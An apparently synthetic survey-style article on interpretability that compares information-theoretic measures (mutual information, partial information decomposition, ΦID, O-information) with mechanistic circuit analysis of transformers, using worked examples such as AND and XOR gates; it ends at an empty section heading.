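# Information-theoretic and mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, from whole-network measures to circuits

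## Two ways of explaining what a network does

Interpretability research studies how the computations inside trained neural networks produce their behaviour. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the computation that results, and in a language model with billions of parameters, nobody can work out that computation just by reading the parameters.

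Two research traditions try to explain what a network does. One uses information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to describe communication. Its researchers treat large parts of a network as sources of signals and measure how much information those parts share, how much only one of them carries, and how much they carry only in combination. The other is mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. It typically produces circuits, which are subgraphs of the network's components and connections that carry out particular tasks. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, suggest dating this tradition to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which is still the basis of network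 training. In the same paper, Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every activation and weight of their network to see whether it solved the task as a person would, but networks have long been too large to inspect this way.

### The parts of a transformer

The main object of study today is the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and researchers call the running value of these vectors the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the tokens and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice, first from an attention module and then from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). For layer k,

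hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ),

where h is the stream and h′ₖ is its value after the attention module has made its addition. The stream at any depth is therefore the original encoding plus everything that the components so far have written into it. As Barez and colleagues explain, this is what lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to linear for any fixed input.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from these scores come the probabilities of the next token.

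An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets a weight, and the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and writes the result into the stream. Heads are the parts that move information between positions. An MLP applies the same transformation at each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The intermediate entries are the MLP's neurons, and they usually far outnumber the dimensions of the stream.

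Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe this design as the dominant choice for scaling language models. Such a layer has N small MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero if the expert did not run. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6 percent.

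### Choosing the units

An analysis can treat any of these parts as its basic unit, and Mueller and colleagues compare the options. A network has few layers, so even a slow method can cover all of them, but each layer does so many things that a finding about it explains little. Neurons are fine-grained and still easy to go through one by one, but most of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for images of cats and for images of cars. Attention heads are fewer than neurons and capture relations between tokens, but a single head also tends to perform several functions. Sets of neurons might do better, but n neurons form 2ⁿ sets, which is too many to check one by one in a large network.

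Another option is a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Directions often match single concepts better than neurons do, but there are infinitely many of them. Researchers therefore have to train another model to find the interesting ones, and that training introduces its own errors.

Experts are a newer candidate for the unit of explanation. Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts from the neurons of 12 models, and found that one neuron inside an expert often sufficed where an ordinary MLP needed several. They conclude that a whole expert is a good unit and can perform a task as specific as closing brackets in LaTeX. They acknowledge that part of the advantage may come from the router, because they tested each expert only on tokens the router had already selected for it.

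The choice of unit matters because a bad one can invalidate the analysis that follows. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) claims that analyses that start from wrong assumptions about a network's basic units "will be doomed". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the milder, more practical conclusion that the unit is itself a hypothesis to test. In their example from the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables from the population after excluding every individually selective neuron, a result that a study of selective neurons alone would have missed.

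Besides the unit, a researcher has to choose which variable to record from it. The output of a head, for example, is a vector. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) use heads and experts as their units but keep only the length of the output vector, one number for each generated token, which they call a simplification. Granularity covers both how fine the units are and how fine the variables are. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) stress that information theory does not settle either choice. They want researchers to give theoretical reasons for their choice and check that the result holds under a different one.

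### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

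It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information is the further difference that a second variable makes to someone who already knows the first:

I(X₂;Y|X₁) = H(Y|X₁) − H(Y|X₁,X₂).

An AND gate, which Riedl and Rosas also use as an example, is small enough to work through by hand. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 only when both coins are 1. Y is then 1 a quarter of the time, and its entropy is 0.811 bits. Now suppose someone looks at X₁. Half the time it is 0, which settles that Y is 0. The other half of the time it is 1, and Y depends entirely on the second coin, so a full bit of uncertainty remains. The average left over is 0.5 bits, and so I(X₁;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. A look at X₂ as well removes the remaining uncertainty, which makes I(X₂;Y|X₁) equal to 0.5 bits. The two amounts add up to the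 0.811 bits that the coins carry together. This is the chain rule:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).

By symmetry, X₂ alone also carries 0.311 bits about Y. Seeing X₂ therefore provides 0.311 bits to someone who has seen neither coin and 0.5 bits to someone who has already seen X₁. Seeing X₁ first can also reduce what X₂ adds, to zero if X₂ is a copy of X₁. Mutual information does not separate the information that sources duplicate from the information they provide only jointly. Partial information decomposition (PID) is an attempt to do so.

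In a network, X₁ and X₂ might be the activity of two attention heads, and Y the next token or the later activity of the same heads. Researchers estimate the probabilities from recordings. Because I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X), mutual information does not indicate the direction of influence. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using information-theoretic quantities to track how a model encodes information, while noting that these quantities do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

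### Observing and intervening

To observe a network is to run it on many inputs, record its activations (the values that its units take) and look for regularities. A common way to do this is probing, in which one trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a layer. To intervene is to change an activation during a run and measure what happens to the output. Researchers may remove a component's contribution, which they call ablation, or replace an activation with its value from a run on another input, which they call activation patching. Mueller and colleagues write the effect as

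IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the unit, z₁ is its value in a normal run, z₂ is the replacement value, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct word. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value of z rather than waiting for inputs that produce it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at one layer predict whether the chatbot will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, that supports a causal claim about the layer under the tested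 conditions, but it doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against a new way of tricking the model.

Observation and intervention can give completely different results. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Probes identified the task from the activations with 100 percent accuracy, yet intervening on any single position transferred the task to another prompt 0 percent of the time. The task transferred only when the intervention covered nearly all the positions. The single-position interventions therefore failed because they covered too little of the prompt, not because the model ignores the information.

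Interventions also have weaknesses. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components often partly compensate, so the measured effect depends on the rest of the network as well as the head. Even a large effect doesn't show what the head does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role. Establishing the role requires an experiment that can distinguish between competing explanations of what the component does.

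Both the information-theoretic and mechanistic traditions use observation and intervention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the first part of their results "purely observational" and then ablate heads and experts. Mueller and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability for finding directions, are correlational on their own.

### Top-down and bottom-up

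The two kinds of explanation are better distinguished by where they start. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe circuit research as bottom-up, because it isolates specific functional units and builds from them towards behaviour. They say it has been remarkably successful at this but has difficulty explaining how the units cooperate, especially when a computation is distributed and nonlinear. Their own approach is top-down. They measure the statistics of interactions between units, leave aside what any single unit represents, and look for organisation across the whole network, such as a "synergistic core" in the middle layers. The weakness of this approach is that it can detect a strong interaction between two heads without showing what the heads compute. They present the top-down view as a complement to circuit research in one place and as an alternative in another. "Complement" fits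 their evidence better, because nothing in their experiments replaces an account of a particular computation.

Other writers use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, apply both terms within mechanistic interpretability, where top-down work proposes an algorithm and then tries to match it to the network, while bottom-up work finds a circuit and then interprets it. Bereska and Gavves call mechanistic interpretability as a whole bottom-up and reserve top-down for the search for high-level concepts in a model's representations. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field similarly, classing representation engineering, which studies patterns across whole populations of neurons, as top-down. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black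 Box*, instead describe all mechanistic methods as sharing a "top-down approach".

From here on, top-down means starting from statistics or theory of the whole network and working towards its parts, and bottom-up means starting from individual components and working towards an explanation of the network's behaviour. Hypothesis-first means guessing an algorithm and then looking for it among the components.

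### Five kinds of claim

Results from either direction can reach more or less far. Riedl and Rosas arrange claims on a ladder of evidence with five rungs: detection, localization, causal identification, control and prediction. They illustrate the rungs with examples and do not define them formally. For the refusing chatbot, the rungs would come to roughly this:

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
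|---|---|---|
| Detection | A pattern exists in the network | Activations somewhere in the model predict refusal |
| Localization | The pattern belongs to particular units | The prediction works at some layers and fails at others |
| Causal identification | A change to those units changes behaviour | Replacing the activations at one layer alters the refusal rate |
| Control | People can use the units to move behaviour in a chosen direction | Adding a certain vector reliably makes the model refuse |
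| Prediction | The account is right about cases that nobody has yet tried | It identifies in advance which new prompts will get past refusal |

Observation is enough for the first two rungs, but causal identification and control require intervention. Success on one rung does not guarantee success on the next. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may identify a mechanism and validate it causally but still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar gap between control and prediction, where ablating a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test set but the circuit proves brittle on different kinds of input.

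Riedl and Rosas place three lines of research on their ladder, and all three so far have only conjectures on the prediction rung. The work on language models by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues and a study of groups of AI agents have experimental results on every rung up to control. A study of people working with AI goes only as far as causal identification.

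## How information decomposition works

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate synergy and redundancy with two letters. If the first letter is in code and the second explains the code, the information is synergistic because a reader needs both to understand the message. If both letters contain the same message in plain text, the information is redundant because either one is enough. In both cases the two letters together convey the whole message, so their joint mutual information with the message is the same.

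*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced PID to tell such cases apart. Researchers still use this framework but disagree on how to measure its parts. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals for doing so.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Take two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y. PID divides what the sources carry about Y into a redundant part R, a part U₁ that is unique to X₁, a part U₂ that is unique to X₂, and a synergistic part S. These parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

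I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

The probabilities determine the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. One part therefore needs its own definition, which in most proposals is redundancy, and the other three follow by subtraction.

Even without that definition, the equations establish two useful facts. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives I(X₂;Y|X₁) = U₂ + S. Conditional mutual information is therefore a mixture of unique information and synergy, just as plain mutual information is a mixture of unique information and redundancy. The equations also fix the difference between redundancy and synergy:

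R − S = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y).

This difference is the co-information. Neuroscientists have widely used it as a measure of synergy (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013, *Quantifying unique information*), but it gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy. In an example from Williams and Beer, half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy cancel to zero.

### XOR, copies and AND

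Two of the standard examples can be decomposed without an extra definition, provided that no part can be negative. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, knowing one input leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y) are both 0. The two inputs together determine the output and carry 1 bit about it. Since R + U₁ = 0 and neither part can be negative, both are zero. U₂ is zero for the same reason, so the whole bit is synergy.

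Now let X₁ and X₂ both be copies of a single fair coin Y. Each carries 1 bit about Y, and so does the pair. The first equation minus the second gives U₂ + S = 0, so U₂ and S are zero. By symmetry U₁ is zero too, and the whole bit is redundant. If one copy is lost, the other still determines Y, whereas losing one input of the XOR gate removes all information about its output.

The AND gate is harder to decompose. The earlier calculation gave 0.311 bits for each coin and 0.811 for the pair, so R − S = 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189. These values allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits. If redundancy is 0, each coin has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189. If it is 0.311, neither coin has any unique information and the synergy is 0.5.

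In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) defend the idea that the coins can have redundancy even though they are independent. They point to the case where both coins are 0. Anyone who sees either coin can then infer that the output is 0, so both coins convey the same fact about it. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from the way the gate combines its inputs, not from correlation between them.

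The most common definitions give the upper end, 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 of synergy. One exception, which Riedl and Rosas work through, measures synergy directly as the most information a message can give about Y while giving none about either coin by itself. The best such message is whether the coins match. Y must be 0 if they differ, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if they match. On average half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the synergy is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

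Real systems usually contain several kinds of information at once. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example with a target of three independent bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted version of the third. The other source contains the second bit and the decryption key. The first bit is unique to one source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic, for a total of 3 bits.

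### Three definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer measure redundancy separately for each outcome of the target. They first calculate how much a source reduces the surprise of a particular outcome y:

I(Y=y;X) = Σₓ p(x|y) [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y|x)].

For each outcome they take the source that provides less, and then average over outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Y=y;Xᵢ).

In the AND gate, an output of 1 has a surprise of 2 bits. Seeing either coin reduces this to 1 bit, so each coin provides 1 bit. When the output is 0, each coin provides 0.082 bits on average. Weighting these amounts by the probability of each output gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits.

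Minimum mutual information (MMI) skips the separate outcomes and compares only the totals:

R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

Barrett proposed the minimum mutual information (MMI) measure of redundancy for variables with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. According to Liardi and colleagues, for these variables it agrees with I_min and with Bertschinger and colleagues' definition when there are two sources and the target is a single variable. MMI is popular because it is easy to compute. It sets redundancy as high as the equations allow, so the source with less information about the target never has any unique information.

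Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. Suppose Alice sees only X₁, Bob sees only X₂, and both make decisions whose rewards depend on Y. X₁ has unique information if there is some decision for which Alice can expect a higher reward than Bob. In the words of *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), she "must be able to prove" that her variable has information Bob's lacks.

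How well Alice can do depends only on the joint distribution of X₁ and Y, and how well Bob can do depends only on that of X₂ and Y. The relation between the two sources does not matter. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider all the joint distributions of X₁, X₂ and Y that leave these two pair distributions unchanged, and call this set Δ_P. They require unique information to be the same throughout the set, while synergy may vary. Because I(X₁;Y|X₂) is the sum of the two, its smallest value in the set is the one with the least synergy:

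U₁ = min I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂), over all Q in Δ_P.

This equals the unique information under the assumption that synergy is zero for at least one distribution in the set. The argument given for this assumption is that synergy concerns how the sources behave jointly, so it should not be detectable from the two pair distributions alone.

In the AND gate, both coins have the same relation to the output, so the set includes a distribution in which X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. In that distribution, X₁ adds no information about the output beyond what X₂ provides, so the minimum, U₁, is zero. The equations then give 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

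The three definitions give different amounts of redundancy in an example from Williams and Beer. The target has three equally likely outcomes, a, b and c. X₁ indicates whether the outcome is c, and X₂ indicates whether it is b. Each source carries 0.918 bits about the target, and together they carry 1.585. I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, because each source always narrows the three possibilities to two or fewer. MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues gives 0.252.

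The table compares the results in bits.

| Target | I_min | MMI | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ XOR X₂ | 1 synergistic | 1 synergistic | 1 synergistic |
| The coin that both sources copy | 1 redundant | 1 redundant | 1 redundant |
| X₁ AND X₂ | 0.311 redundant, 0.5 synergistic | 0.311 redundant, 0.5 synergistic | 0.311 redundant, 0.5 synergistic |
| One of three outcomes | 0.585 redundant, 0.333 unique to each, 0.333 synergistic | 0.918 redundant, 0.667 synergistic | 0.252 redundant, 0.667 unique to each |
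| The pair (X₁, X₂) | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic | 1 unique to each |

### The dispute over two independent bits

The last row of the table, which has caused the most argument, has two independent fair bits as sources and the pair of them as the target. The target contains 2 bits and each source carries 1. MMI gives min{1, 1} = 1 bit of redundancy, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. I_min gives the same result, since either source reduces the surprise of every outcome from 2 bits to 1. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, the set Δ_P contains only the true distribution, because the target determines both sources. U₁ is therefore I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 1 bit. U₂ is also 1 bit, so redundancy and synergy are both 0.

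Harder, Salge and Polani objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that I_min treats the two bits as redundant because they provide the same amount of information, even though the information itself differs. They proposed what researchers now call the identity axiom, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is the pair of sources. In this example, that mutual information is zero.

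The other side replies that the target's four values are only labels, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 could equally be called A, B, C and D. If X₁ is 0, it rules out C and D. If X₂ is 0, it rules out B and D. When both are 0, both sources rule out D, which is some reason to count this as shared information under a definition that depends only on probabilities. Liardi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among PID measures to this case.

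The identity axiom seems the better guide for studying interactions inside a network. Suppose two units never interact, and each receives its own random bit at the start of a run and keeps it throughout. If their present states are the sources and their joint next state is the target, this is the system in the last row of the table, for which both I_min and MMI give 1 bit of synergy. One of the tests of emergence that Riedl and Rosas describe uses the same kind of sources and target, so a positive score with MMI doesn't show that the units interact. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking any analysis on this system and repeating it with a redundancy measure from a different family.

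Studies of AI models differ in their definitions, sources and targets. Halder and colleagues use the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues to find repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning, with the final answer as the target. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, apply the same definition to 26 models, with image features and text features as the sources and the model's answer as the target. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use another definition to test whether a model has forgotten deleted data. They train one classifier on the model's activations before the deletion and another on its activations afterward, and require both to make the same predictions. Redundancy is the information the classifiers can extract under that restriction.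 Because of these differences, amounts of redundancy are not necessarily comparable across the studies.

The decomposition also depends on the choice of target. Rauh and colleagues show that adding detail to the target can turn redundant information into unique information. In the AND gate, the coins share 0.311 bits about the output, but the redundancy falls to zero if the target also includes the coins themselves. A researcher who records the full output vector of an attention head, rather than just its length, may see a different balance of redundant and unique information for this reason alone.

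### Properties that cannot hold together

Researchers have tried to settle such disputes by listing properties that any good measure should have. Williams and Beer began with three axioms. The order of the sources must not matter. The redundancy of a single source with itself must equal its mutual information with the target. Adding a source must never increase redundancy, and must leave it unchanged if the new source contains one of the old ones. Many researchers also want every part to be non-negative, since a negative amount of information is hard to interpret.

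Rauh and colleagues proved that these properties conflict with the identity axiom once there are three sources. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, let X₃ be their XOR, and let the target be all three values. Any two of the values determine the third, so the target contains 2 bits. Any two single sources are independent, so by the identity axiom they share no information about the target. The same axiom implies that X₁ shares 1 bit with the pair (X₂, X₃), because that pair determines X₁. Likewise, X₂ shares 1 bit with (X₁, X₃), and X₃ shares 1 bit with (X₁, X₂). PID treats these as separate parts, which add up to 3 bits, so some other part must be negative for the total to be 2.

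The properties wanted of a decomposition cannot all hold at once, and Liardi and colleagues describe which ones different researchers have given up. I_min keeps the original axioms and non-negative parts but violates the identity axiom. Ince, and also Finn and Lizier, accept negative parts, which they interpret as misinformation or as a sign of mechanistic redundancy. Chicharro has suggested giving up the rule that relabelling the target must not change the result.

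Later work makes a compromise look less likely. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that the conflict remains even if the identity axiom applies only to independent sources. It also proves that non-negative parts, a chain rule for the target, and invariance under relabelling cannot all hold together, even without the identity axiom. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems whose parts are identical but whose total information differs, so no rule for adding up the parts can give the correct total for both. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the three coins of Rauh and colleagues to show that the parts of the two-source subsystems add up to more than the 2 bits in the whole system.

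The conflict that Rauh and colleagues found does not affect systems with two sources. For these systems, the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies the identity axiom and the two-source versions of the original axioms, with no negative parts. Researchers can also apply it to a larger system by sorting the sources into two groups, for instance to measure the information that one head carries and all the other heads together do not.

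### More than two sources

With three sources, redundancy and synergy can combine. For example, some information may be available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together, which makes it redundant between a single source and a synergistic pair. PID has one part for each possible list of such alternatives, where each alternative is a group of one or more sources and no group contains another. For two sources, the four possible lists correspond to R, U₁, U₂ and S.

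To calculate the parts, one starts with the redundancy between all the single sources and works upwards. The redundancy of any list α includes everything that is already available from simpler lists, so one subtracts it:

part(α) = redundancy(α) − the sum of all parts below α.

The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579, six give 7,828,352, and eight give more than 5 × 10²². Large language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so a full decomposition over heads is infeasible.

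Riedl and Rosas list four ways around this. Researchers can calculate only the parts that interest them. They can use a reduced decomposition, in which the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of sources. They can decompose many small subsets, such as all the pairs or triplets, and combine the results. Or they can calculate a single number that summarises the balance between redundancy and synergy. Reduced decompositions still require computation that grows exponentially with the number of sources, because each part requires a calculation over all the sources' joint states.

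Analysing small subsets of the sources is the easiest option, but it can miss synergy entirely. Let Y be the XOR of three independent fair coins, X₁, X₂ and X₃, so that Y is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing X₁ and X₂ doesn't help predict Y, because X₃ is equally likely to make it 0 or 1. The same is true of the other two pairs, so every pair has a joint mutual information of 0 with Y, and its redundancy, unique information and synergy are all 0. Yet the three coins together determine Y and carry 1 bit of information about it, which an analysis of every pair would fail to detect.

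A computation that is only partly of this kind would leave some trace in the pairs. But low average synergy across pairs is not evidence that larger groups have none. This limitation applies to the work of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who measure attention heads and experts two at a time.

### Information that changes form over time

PID has a single target, even if that target has several components. With the joint future of two units as the target, it shows how the information is distributed between the units now, but not how it will be distributed at the next step. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano and colleagues introduced, covers both. It starts from the time-delayed mutual information, which is what the present states of two units reveal about their next states:

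I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1)).

At each of the two times the information can be redundant, unique to one unit, unique to the other, or synergistic. Four forms now and four forms later make 4² = 16 parts, which researchers write with arrows. Three small systems show what the arrows mean, each with 1 bit of information that passes from one step to the next:

- **U₁ → R.** Both units copy the present state of X₁, while the present state of X₂ is an unrelated coin. The bit was unique to X₁ and becomes redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call this copying.
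- **S → U₁.** X₁ takes on the XOR of the two present states, and X₂ becomes a fresh random coin. The bit was available only from the pair and is now available from X₁. They associate this part with "downward causation", in which the whole affects a component.
- **S → S.** Both next states are random, except that their XOR always equals the XOR of the present states. Neither unit by itself reveals anything at either time, but the pair carries the bit throughout.

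"Downward causation" promises too much if the data are only recordings, since both units may be responding to some third unit.

ΦID also has the problem of the missing definition. Ordinary mutual information gives nine equations, one for each pairing of X₁, X₂ or both now with X₁, X₂ or both later. There are 16 unknowns, so the other seven equations have to come from a redundancy measure. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they use I_min, whereas Riedl and Rosas describe the same experiments as using MMI. Of the 16 parts, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two, S → S to measure synergy and R → R to measure redundancy. Their results are therefore about information that stays in the same form from one generated token to the next. Synergistic information that becomes unique to one head would not count towards their synergy score.

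### The O-information

The O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the choice of a redundancy measure. It is a single number for a whole set of variables, with no distinction between sources and target:

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σᵢ [H(Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ)],

where n is the number of variables and X₋ᵢ stands for all of them except Xᵢ. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. The formula requires only 2n + 1 entropies, compared with the millions of parts in a six-source PID.

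Take the two inputs and the output of an XOR gate as the three variables. Together they have an entropy of 2 bits, because any two of them determine the remaining one. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, and each pair has 2. So

Ω = (3 − 2) × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

For three copies of one fair coin, the entropy of the whole set, of every pair and of every single variable is 1 bit:

Ω = (3 − 2) × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1.

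With three variables, the O-information equals the co-information, R − S. With four or more, it has a clear advantage over the interaction information, an older measure that extends the same idea to larger sets. Williams and Beer found that the interaction information is +1 both for three coins and their XOR, the purest case of synergy, and for four copies of one coin, the purest case of redundancy. The O-information is −2 for the first system and +2 for the second.

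Like the co-information, the O-information gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, not the amount of each. The AND gate scores −0.189, although the common definitions find 0.311 bits of redundancy there. Two independent bits and a target that contains both score 0. Both sides in the dispute can accept that value, because they disagree about the amounts of redundancy and synergy but not about the difference. But three unrelated coins also score 0, so Riedl and Rosas advise reporting a measure of overall strength next to the O-information, such as the total correlation, which is the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy. It is 2 bits for the two independent bits with their target, and 0 for the unrelated coins.

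### How many neurons must be read together

A PID can also yield a summary that is easier to interpret. *A measure of the complexity of neural representations based on partial information decomposition* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces representational complexity, which measures how many neurons one has to read together, on average, to obtain the information that a layer carries about the correct label. It is calculated by finding the smallest group of neurons that gives access to each part of the decomposition, then averaging the group sizes, weighted by each part's share of the total information.

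Two copies of a coin have a complexity of 1, since one source is enough. An XOR gate has a complexity of 2, and a three-coin XOR has a complexity of 3. The AND gate has 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, so its complexity is (0.311 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 0.811, or about 1.6.

Ehrlich and colleagues measured this in image classifiers whose neurons could take only a limited number of values. They calculated it directly for small layers, and for larger ones they sampled subsets of neurons or merged neurons into groups. In networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and over the course of training. Information about the label thus became available from fewer neurons at a time.

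## What a measured bit means in a deterministic network

The coins and gates in the earlier examples have only a few possible values, so their probabilities are enough to calculate every mutual information exactly. The neurons of an ordinary network output real numbers, and the network is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activations. In such a network, the mutual information between the input X and a hidden layer T is usually either infinite or a constant that training doesn't change. To get a finite value that changes during training, researchers have to restrict the network or the measurement, and the value they get depends on the restriction they choose.

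### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Suppose first that the input X is discrete, with N equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ N bits. The input determines the layer's activations T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) = H(T). An activation function such as tanh is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different values to the same one. The weights before it can map two inputs to the same point only if they have certain exact values, which has probability zero for randomly chosen weights. Each input therefore has its own activation vector, and H(T) = log₂ N. Training moves these vectors without merging them. With 4,096 inputs, every layer carries 12 bits about the input from the first epoch (pass through the training data) to the last.

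Now let X be continuous, for example uniform between 0 and 1, and let T = tanh(X). The general definition of mutual information divides the ranges of both variables into cells, calculates the information between the cells, and takes the upper limit over all divisions. If we divide the range of T into n equally likely cells, and the range of X into the n corresponding cells, the cell of X determines the cell of T. The cells therefore share log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for 2 cells and 10 bits for 1,024. This grows without limit as n increases, so the mutual information between X and T is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives a short general proof along these lines.

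In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018), Amjad and Geiger proved that the value is infinite in every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem covers tanh, the sigmoid function and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The value stays infinite even if deeper layers have fewer neurons, because a deterministic network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of the activations, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains.

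Ordinary ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero, can destroy information. An example based on one by Amjad and Geiger uses two ReLU neurons whose difference, ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − 0.1), is 0 up to a, rises to 0.1 at a + 0.1, and then stays flat. Suppose that half the inputs lie between 0 and 0.4 and the other half between 0.6 and 1. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5, the rise falls in the gap, so the output has only two values and the mutual information is exactly 1 bit, whatever the value of a within that range. If a = 0.3, the inputs between 0.3 and 0.4 lie on the rise, and the mutual information is infinite.

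Computers have finite precision, so the value is never actually infinite. But Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, found that almost no information is lost between layers at the usual 32-bit precision.

### How a bin width changes the answer

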